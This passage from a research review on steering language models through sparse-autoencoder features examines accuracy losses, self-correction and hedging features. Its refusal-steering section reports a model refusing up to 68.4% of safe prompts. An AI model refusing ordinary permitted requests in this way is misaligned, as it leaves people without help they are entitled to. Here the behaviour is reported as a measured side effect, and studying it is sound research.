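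The results on other models support part of the conclusion. On Gemma, strengthening three features together at +200 each triggered the repetition rules in 58.3% of 36 practical answers, compared with 1.7% of 120 answers for random directions of the same size. Strengthening one feature at +200 triggered the rules in no answers, but at +400, a slightly larger push than the joint one, it triggered them in 38.9%. Much of the joint effect could therefore come from the size of the push.

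On Llama, suppressing three features together at −10 triggered the rules in 20.8% of 24 practical answers, with an $R$ of 0.30. Suppressing one feature with a push of about the same size gave 12.5% and 0.27, while random directions gave 0% and 0.90. Strengthening the features instead gave an $R$ of 0.42 for three features and 0.79 for one, compared with 0.94 for random directions. Feature directions did more damage than random ones on Llama, but combining features clearly added damage only when they were strengthened.

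### Models that correct themselves

A steered answer can also recover partway through. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to explain everyday tasks while strengthening an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt still included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

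Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. Each feature's strength was set so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100.

| Model | Steered answers | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,512 | At most 1.2% | Under 1% |
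| Gemma-2-27B | 4,914 | At most 1.2% | Under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,668 | At most 1.2% | Under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4,948 | At most 1.2% | Under 1% |

Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The effect isn't specific to SAE features, since steering the 70B model with vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced successful corrections in 3.6% of 278 answers.

A model that restarts its answer may be detecting the disturbance in its activations, or it may only be responding to the off-topic words it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having the unsteered 70B model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers. The model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, so the text alone can trigger a restart. About 95% of the corrections improved the answer.

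With steering on throughout, the model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same prompts, and about half of those corrections helped. The difference in how often it corrected itself is partly due to how the prompts were selected, because the test needed long off-topic openings and so excluded prompts where the steered model had corrected itself early. The difference in how often the corrections helped is better evidence that continued steering makes recovery harder.

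McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model stays on topic after a correction only because it has recent on-topic text to follow. In 447 successful corrections, the text after the restart had an average relevance score of 54.5. When they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening written without steering, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. They infer that recent text explains only about half of the recovery. However, they selected the 447 corrections because the model had improved and didn't select the other continuations this way, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

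The rates also depend on design choices. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at layer 33 with features from an SAE trained on layer 50, because this produced clearer self-correction. They counted only explicit restarts, not silent returns to the topic. They tried a second judge to detect silent returns, but didn't use it because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 to answers the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10. Because they tested only one large model, they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training.

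These rates may not apply to hedging or hypothetical features. McKenzie and colleagues mostly excluded features with abstract labels, including conversational styles, because models are worse at detecting that kind of steering. For example, a model is more likely to detect that it is writing about body positions than that it is overusing "might".

Suppressing a hedging feature could affect self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction, some of them labeled as relating to hesitation or expressing uncertainty. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing similarly active random features did not reduce it. They didn't zero the uncertainty features separately, so it's unclear whether those features contributed to the drop.

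## Testing whether factual answers stay correct

A steered answer can be fluent but false, and measures of repetition or vocabulary would not detect the error. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The model then produced text saying that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic that first appeared about 30 years after his death.

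Checking every claim by hand, as with the photosynthesis text, is slow. Researchers therefore mostly use tests with one correct answer per question:

- MMLU covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, law, medicine and philosophy. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.
- PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical research, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer. Its standard form supplies most of the study's abstract, so it tests reading at least as much as recall.
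- GPQA has difficult four-option science questions at graduate level. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198.

O'Brien and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and the GSM8K mathematics problems, which have no options to choose from.

### Why a score can fall

Suppose a test question on the capital of Australia has the options A) Sydney, B) Melbourne, C) Canberra and D) Perth. A steered model can lose the point in at least five ways.

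| Cause | Possible answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | "A" | State the fact in the prompt and ask again |
| Failed reasoning | "The capital is Canberra, so the answer is A" | Compare one-step questions with questions that need several steps |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that" | Count refusals separately |
| Wrong format | "It might be Canberra" | Read the answers that lack a letter, or compare the model's probabilities for the four letters |
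| Letter bias | "A", whatever the options | Shuffle the options and ask again |

The fourth row matters most for a hedging feature, because a program that looks for a letter marks a successful hedge wrong.

It helps to split accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times a$$

Here $v$ is the share of questions that get a readable answer, and $a$ is the accuracy among those answers. If steering lowers only $v$, the model may still contain the facts. But $a$ can also be misleading, because the questions that still get readable answers may be the easy ones. A fair test compares $a$ with the unsteered model's accuracy on those same questions.

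### Refusal features and lost accuracy

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They had the model refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 and tested its effect on 250 prompts. Feature 22373, from an SAE on layer 6, raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

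| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

(The refusal columns come from the WildGuard test.)

The steered model's accuracy fell in all the main subject groups of MMLU, including mathematics. Refusals don't seem to explain the drop. The model did refuse many safe prompts, but O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests.

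They did find letter bias. The steered model chose C much more often than any other letter. A simple mixture shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model answers C automatically on a share $s$ of the questions, scoring 25% there, and keeps its normal accuracy on the rest:

$$0.25\,s + 0.688\,(1 - s) = 0.360$$

This gives $s \approx 0.75$. A model that answered C regardless of the question three times in four, and kept its original accuracy the rest of the time, would get the same MMLU score as the model clamped to 12. Shuffling the answer options would test for this. Letter bias can't explain the whole effect, though, because GSM8K has no answer letters and its score fell even more.

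The SAE itself accounts for little of the loss. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without steering, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and the other two scores rose slightly. Strengthening the philosophy feature, which is unrelated to safety, also lowered the scores, in some cases by more than steering the safety feature did.

Loss of knowledge can't explain some of the scores in a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With one refusal feature clamped to 6, MMLU accuracy was 3.7%, whereas picking letters at random would give 25%. If the readable answers were at least as accurate as random guesses, at most about 15% of the questions received one. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly stopped producing answers in the expected form, though O'Brien and colleagues don't make this claim.

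The other Llama feature shows that the choice of test matters.

| Clamp value | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Between clamp values of 2 and 3, the TruthfulQA score fell by 7 points and the GSM8K score by nearly 70. One possible reason for the difference is that a GSM8K solution takes many tokens, and steering disturbs each of them. If every token had a 2% chance of making the answer wrong, a one-token answer would stay correct 98% of the time, but a 100-token solution only $0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$ of the time. A multiple-choice test with short answers could therefore miss errors that steering would cause in a longer explanation of the same facts.

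### A large drop on Gemma 3

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B. They took the three features in layer 22 that best separated reasoning from other text and added each one's decoder vector at twice the feature's maximum activation. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Steered feature | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
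| None | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

(AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.)

Ma and colleagues report that, overall, steering either changed accuracy minimally or lowered it. The change was minimal for feature 578, but steering feature 1053 cut the number of correct GPQA answers by almost two thirds.

This score of 13.6% is again below the guessing rate, since it means 27 correct answers out of 198 and guessing should give about 50. The result would fit a model that guesses on 55% of the questions and gives no usable answer to the others. It would fit equally well if the model keeps its normal accuracy on 36% of the questions and never finishes the rest, perhaps because it loops until it reaches the token limit. The model would have lost its knowledge of science in the first case but possibly none of it in the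 second, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

The three features are also hard to compare because each push was scaled to its own feature's maximum, and activations at this layer vary widely. On reasoning text, the candidate features had a median of about 144 and a 90th percentile of about 2,010. Feature 1053 may have done more damage because its push was larger. The test included no random directions to check this.

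These features may be more about style than the way they were selected suggests, since many of the candidates responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing. If features 1053 and 0 also respond to style, then strengthening a stylistic feature was enough to cause large drops in accuracy.

### Steering towards fourteen styles

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary style steering. It used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that separate the two, and sets new activation values for those features. Auto Steer usually changes several features at once, so the results don't show the effect of any single feature.

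The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of behaviour, including "concise and direct", "professional and formal", "funny" and "authoritative and confident", and chose 171 MMLU questions at random, three from each of the 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under every description, reasoning in writing first. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the described behaviour.

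| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

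Asking for a style in the prompt didn't reduce accuracy, so the instruction to be funny or formal didn't cause the loss seen with steering. But prompting changed the behaviour much less than Auto Steer did, and a prompt that changed the style as strongly might have reduced accuracy somewhat.

Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On the 8B model, accuracy under Auto Steer was 60.8% for "concise" and 61.4% for "persuasive", but 33.3% for "emotional", 32.2% for "humorous" and 24.7% for "educational". MMLU questions rarely lead to emotional or humorous answers, so steering has to change more to produce them. That doesn't explain the low accuracy for "educational", a style that ought to suit exam questions.

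One of the 14 behaviours was "misleading and ambiguous". Wrong answers under it may mean that steering worked, so they aren't clearly a side effect. But that behaviour alone can't account for the overall result, because even if the 8B model had scored zero on it, the other 13 would average 49.9%, still 14 points below the unsteered model.

Answer format is a more serious problem. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and they report that missing tags were closely associated with incoherent text. They also found that less coherent answers were less often correct, with a correlation of about 0.30 on both models. They conclude that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning, but the scoring rule produces part of this correlation because it marks untagged answers, which tend to be incoherent, as wrong. Hard questions could add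 to it by making answers both confused and wrong. Separating these effects would require comparing the accuracy of only the tagged steered answers with that of unsteered answers to the same questions.

The tests used only the tool's default steering strength. The 70B model lost less accuracy than the 8B model, but this may be because the default steers the larger model less strongly.

### How large a drop has to be

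Even an unchanged model would get a somewhat different score on a different set of questions. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 60% accuracy on 171 questions, this gives

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{171}} \approx 0.073$$

or about ±7 percentage points. A difference between two scores is noisier still, because both contain error. If we treat the scores as independent, the margin for a difference is

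$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the main results. For Phi-3 Mini it uses the usual sizes of the public test sets.

| Steering and test | Questions | Drop in points | Margin | Exceeds the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, refusal at 10, MMLU | About 14,000 | 10.2 | ±1.1 | Yes |
| Phi-3 Mini, refusal at 10, GSM8K | About 1,300 | 12.5 | ±3.2 | Yes |
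| Phi-3 Mini, refusal at 10, TruthfulQA | About 800 | 4.9 | ±4.7 | Barely |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer, all styles | 171 | 17.8 | ±10.4 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer, all styles | 171 | 12.1 | ±8.5 | Yes |
| Llama 8B, "emotional" | 171 | 30.8 | ±10.1 | Yes |
| Llama 8B, "concise" | 171 | 3.3 | ±10.3 | No |
| Gemma 3, feature 1053, GPQA | 198 | 24.3 | ±8.3 | Yes |
| Gemma 3, feature 0, GPQA | 198 | 17.7 | ±8.8 | Yes |
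| Gemma 3, feature 578, GPQA | 198 | 4.6 | ±9.4 | No |
| Gemma 3, feature 0, AIME | 30 | 16.7 | ±19.1 | No |

The large drops are real, whatever their cause. The small ones could reflect either no effect or a loss large enough to matter. For "concise", the true change could range from a gain of 7 points to a loss of nearly 14.

For the Auto Steer averages, I used 171 as the sample size because all 2,394 answers behind each average come from the same 171 questions. Counting every answer separately would shrink the margin for a single score to about ±2 points, which is too narrow. Picking out individual styles is also risky, because even if steering had no effect, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

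### Why paired comparison is better

The margins above don't account for the fact that the steered and unsteered models answered the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, and that variation affects both scores equally. A paired comparison removes it by using only the questions where the result changed.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that went from right to wrong under steering, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. Then

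$$\text{drop} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With steering on feature 578, Gemma's GPQA score fell from 75 correct answers to 66, so $b - c = 9$, but many pairs of $b$ and $c$ give that difference.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | Paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 4.5 | ±2.9 |
| 40 | 31 | 4.5 | ±8.3 |

In the first case, steering made nine correct answers wrong and corrected none, which is unlikely to be chance. In the second, it changed 71 answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the net loss of nine could easily be chance. The published totals are the same in both cases, so anyone running such a test should publish the result for each question.

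The second case would also be a concern, because a user whose answer changed from right to wrong gets no benefit from someone else's correction. But steering may not have caused all 71 changes. Ma and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so they would need a second unsteered run to measure how many changes come from sampling alone.

Sampling each question several times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 171 questions correctly. Ten samples per question would cut the margin of error from ±7.3 points to ±2.3. If the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, ten samples give the same information as one.

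### What a flat score means

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at nine steering strengths from −20 to 20, with ten samples per question. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly level between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) reports a similar pattern on PubMedQA.

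Ronge and colleagues object that unchanged MMLU accuracy doesn't show the features work. A feature that does nothing between −5 and 5 would also leave accuracy unchanged.

The objection is right about MMLU taken alone, but the same researchers also measured bias and political opinion in that range. Between −5 and 5:

- Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points.
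- Strengthening a feature for left-wing ideology lowered that share by 47 points, and took anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero.
- Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 points and the age bias score by 13.

These features clearly affect the model's answers, including its free text, in the range where MMLU scores stay flat. The unsteered model offered completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" with "she" and with "he". With the gender bias feature set to 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and discussed the history of nursing. At 12, which is outside the safe range, it wrote about elementary school teachers.

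The reply doesn't apply to every feature. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, while the anti-abortion feature changed them by 21.6. For the immigration feature, Ronge and colleagues could be right that a flat MMLU score partly reflects a weak effect. Any test of side effects therefore needs to measure the intended effect at the same steering strength.

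A score can also stay flat while the model's confidence changes. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of an answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2. An opinion answer that started at 50% rises to 88%. If the same shift works against a correct factual answer that started at 99%, its probability falls only to 93%, so the model still answers correctly almost every time. Answers to opinion questions may therefore change a lot simply because their probabilities started near 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that reading the probability of each option directly would be more precise than sampling. It would also reveal drops in confidence before they lead to wrong answers.

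Even within the range, a neutrality feature lowered accuracy on BBQ, the benchmark used for the bias scores, while reducing bias. "Not enough information" is the correct answer to only some BBQ questions. A feature that makes a model more neutral might make it choose that option too often, and a hedging feature could do the same.

Durmus lists features for agreement and refusal among the 29, O'Brien and colleagues steered refusal and philosophy, and Auto Steer combined several features into each style. None of these experiments isolates a feature for hedging or hypothetical phrasing, and all used models released between March 2024 and March 2025. The results give good reason to expect strong steering to reduce accuracy, but they are not enough to predict how much a hedging feature would reduce it in a newer model.

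## Hedging features: when wording and correctness are linked

A factual test gives "Canberra" and "It might be Canberra" the same mark, provided its scoring method can parse the second answer, but a person is more likely to check the second. Steering a model's uncertainty can therefore help or mislead people even if accuracy doesn't change. It can also lower accuracy directly, by replacing correct answers with "I don't know."

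### Wording, confidence, abstention and accuracy

Four things are easy to confuse here:

- *Hedged wording* is the "might" in "It might be Canberra".
- *Stated confidence* is a number the model gives, such as 4 out of 5.
- *Abstention* is declining to answer.
- *The chance of being right* is how often the model's answers to such questions are correct, whatever they sound like.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the uncertainty of an answer's wording by its effect on a listener:

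$$\text{VU}(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

Here $P$ is the claim, $U$ the answer and $C$ the question. If the answer "Canberra" would make a listener 95% sure of the claim, the answer's verbal uncertainty is 0.05. If "Hmm, maybe Canberra" would make them 60% sure, that answer's verbal uncertainty is 0.40.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hedging words don't express exact percentages, but unhedged answers should at least be correct more often than hedged ones. The table shows four ways to hedge 100 answers, 60 of which are correct in every row.

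| Where the hedges go | Plain answers | Plain and right | Hedged answers | Hedged and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 60 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Mostly on right answers | 60 | 24 | 40 | 36 |

A reader who believes the plain answers and checks the hedged ones would accept 6 false answers in the third row, compared with 40 in the first. In the last row, they would accept 36 false answers and waste 36 checks on true ones. Hedging every answer could still be calibrated if readers take "might" to mean a 60% chance of being true, but it doesn't help them choose what to check.

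Steering every answer by the same amount tends to produce the result in the second row. The result in the third row requires steering to affect wrong answers more than right ones, so a useful experiment has to measure the effect on both.

### Twenty features for "might"

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) studied uncertainty in Qwen3-4B with short logic stories. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the correct answer is that the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the correct answer is that it *might* be. Wording and correctness are the same thing in this task, since a plain "is" in the second story is an error.

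The dataset had 150 stories where the answer was certain and 300 where it was not. The model answered either in words, with "I don't know" as an option, or with a confidence score from 1 to 5. It almost never hedged when the answer was certain, but it often expressed certainty when the answer was uncertain.

The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked in layers 20 to 29 and used only stories the model had answered correctly. They ranked features by how much more active each one was on one kind of story than on the other. They then ranked the 500 most selective features by how strongly each one pushed the next word towards "is" and "did" or towards "might" and "could". After averaging the two ranks, they kept the top 20 features for uncertainty.

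They then multiplied the activations of these 20 features on the stories where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Answer format | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected at three times normal activation |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

(The appendix counts 33 errors in words, not 34. Both counts leave out answers that listed every box or repeated the story.)

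For answers in words, multiplying the top 20 uncertainty features by 1.5 already corrected 23 of the 34 errors. On these stories, fewer than half of all the uncertainty features were active, and the active ones averaged 68% of their usual strength. If the top 20 are like the rest, multiplying by 1.5 brings the active ones back to about their usual strength, since $1.5 \times 0.68 \approx 1.02$. Much of the correction may therefore not require unusually strong activation.

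On stories where the model had correctly hedged, scaling the hedging features down to 75%, 50% and 25% of their activation reduced correct hedging from 99% to 69%, 39% and 16%. Setting them to zero reduced it to 0%, and the model mostly wrote a confident "is" or "did" instead. Suppressing random features had no effect. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features on stories with certain answers also had no effect, so Mazzaccara and colleagues suggest that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it.

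The ranking favoured features that promote "might" and "could", so the results for answers in words partly reflect how the features were chosen. Abstention is better evidence of a more general effect, since "I don't know" contains neither word. In the abstention test, the boost raised accuracy on the uncertain stories from 72.7% to 82.7%. It also helped somewhat in translation, raising accuracy from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese.

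The confidence scores hardly changed, even though the feature controls the word "might". On the wrongly certain answers, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, and the boost was too small to overcome that.

### Boosting only the known errors

Mazzaccara and colleagues applied the boost only to answers they already knew were wrong. This is a good test of whether the features can cause hedging, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers the same boost would spoil. Because every steered answer started out wrong, accuracy could only stay level or rise.

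Someone using the model wouldn't have the answer key, so they would have to steer every answer or guess which ones are wrong. If they steered every answer in the abstention test, the boost would correct 30, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it would also make the model say "I don't know" in the 150 stories whose answer is certain. If it did so in 30 of those, or 20%, the total number of correct answers wouldn't change. If it did so in 60, steering would do more harm than good.

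There is some reason to hope it would be low, because the boost multiplies activations, so features that are inactive on the certain stories would stay inactive. However, the selection threshold only required average activations to differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, so some of the 20 features may be quite active on both kinds of story.

A separate test suggests that steering can introduce unwarranted hedging. It used 70 questions about ordinary actions, such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling, and set the 20 features to their typical values from the uncertain stories. Some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and "someone can start a fire" became "someone could start a fire", even though the right answer to these questions is a confident yes. Answers that were already very certain stayed that way.

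A cruder intervention would make a good comparison for feature steering. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies abstention in models that read both images and text, includes a baseline that adds a fixed amount to the score of the abstention option. This baseline would also appear to work if it were applied only to known errors. Steering the features is useful only if it outperforms the baseline when both are applied to every question.

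### Features for known and unknown names

Logic stories contain all the information needed to solve them, but most factual questions require the model to recall something. In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features that seem to track whether it can. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

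For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of a name:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature is active. A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. They computed the score separately for the four types of entity and ranked features by their lowest score, so that a feature for obscure athletes alone couldn't win. The same formula with the terms reversed finds features for known names.

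They took these features from SAEs trained on the base model and used them to steer the instruction-tuned model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions for each type of entity. It even refused to state where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model fabricate facts. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the unsteered model responded that it had no access to such information, while the steered model described him as a professional baseball player and gave a date of birth.

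The model's attention suggests how this works. When Gemma completes a fact about a film, early attention heads gather the parts of the title into its last token. Later heads attend to that token and copy the needed fact, such as the director, to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even for a known entity, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it.

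The unknown-entity feature seems to interfere with retrieving the fact as well as with deciding whether to answer. Steering this feature to make the model hedge might therefore change more than the wording, because the model might also fail to retrieve the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma model that was active on phrases like "for reasons unknown" and tended to be more active before wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher on this feature than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They used the feature only to predict errors and did not steer it.

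### Detecting ignorance without controlling it

In a later replication, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar signal in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B but couldn't use it to improve calibration. The best single SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A difference-of-means vector scored 0.859, which is about the same given the uncertainty in both figures. Steering the SAE feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

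Vicentino then switched off 200 features at once, or 0.3% of the SAE. This changed the output far more than switching off 200 random features did, but it also made the model invent more. When Claude judged the answers about known entities, wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. The starting rate of 8% is strangely low for entities the model supposedly knows, so correct answers had little room to fall. Even so, the experiment shows that a comparison with random features can establish that an effect is specific to the chosen ones, but judging whether the effect is good requires checking the answers.

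Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, went back to the original Gemma features and asked whether their normal activity matters. They first reproduced the strong effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at about twice the length of the residual stream raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then edited only the last token of the name and tried two values:

| Unknown-entity feature set to | Change in abstention | 95% interval |
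|---|---|---|
| A high but natural value (95th percentile) | +1.5 points | −1.2 to 4.2 |
| The value reached by the published steering | +12.0 points | Not given |

The second value is higher than any the feature reached without steering, and it raised abstention by 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.6) more than the natural value did. Natural values therefore had little or no effect. The full 46-point effect also required steering to continue through the rest of the prompt.

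They tested the known-entity feature with pairs of names for the same thing, one common and one rare, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one improved accuracy by 11.2 points. When they kept the rare name but copied in the whole residual stream vector from the common one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helps the model recall the fact is present at the token where they copied the vector, but very little of it seems to be in this feature.

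These findings don't fully overturn the earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and refusals fell sharply. That edit acts at all layers and tokens, whereas Che and Li changed one value at one token, so the direction may matter across the whole computation even though that single value doesn't. Still, it seems doubtful that a strong steering result proves the model normally relies on the feature.

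Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found another feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, at layer 22. It was active on 88% of fake names and on no real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities.

They had more success with a direction built from the model's output vocabulary, contrasting cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". On 100 questions about fake entities, adding this direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. They also steered the model on 50 questions about real entities, a check the logic-story experiment lacked, and saw no false refusals. With only 50 questions, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

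### One direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues tried to make hedging selective. They started by comparing how uncertain an answer sounds with how uncertain the model is about its meaning. To measure the second, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SU} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

*Semantic uncertainty* is 0 if all ten samples name Canberra, and 0.69 if five name Canberra and five name Sydney. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between semantic uncertainty and how uncertain the wording sounded averaged only 0.34 across three sets of factual questions, and was 0.05 on one of them. The model often sounded sure even when its answers varied between samples.

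They then computed a difference-of-means vector between the questions that the model answered with the most and the least verbal uncertainty, as judged by a larger Llama model. This vector is a single direction but not an SAE feature. Adding it made answers sound less certain in all three small models they tested, and subtracting it made answers sound more certain. Vectors computed from different question sets were similar, especially from the middle layers onwards.

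The strength of the push depends on the question $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\big(\text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

with semantic uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The clip keeps the result between zero and a maximum. If an answer scores 0.8 for semantic and 0.1 for verbal uncertainty, the push is 0.7. If it already sounds as uncertain as it is, there is no push. They steered only the answers that a trained detector flagged as likely to be false, so the method doesn't need an answer key when it runs.

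The table averages the three question sets. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of questions before and after steering.

| Model | Wrong, sounds certain | Wrong, hedged | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
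| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms, while correct answers fell by between 0.8 and 2.1 points. The small Llama model lost roughly one correct answer for every five confident errors it avoided. This trade-off looks good, and we can judge it because the experiment measured both confident errors and correct answers.

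Much of the change was abstention, although Ji and colleagues were aiming for nuanced hedges. In Llama 8B, refusals rose by 8.8 points and hedged errors by only 3.4. Qwen came closer to the aim, as its hedged errors rose more than its refusals.

The random control also explains part of the gain. On Llama 8B, random vectors of the same strength, applied to the same flagged answers, gave these rates of confident error:

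| Questions | No steering | Random vector | Uncertainty vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

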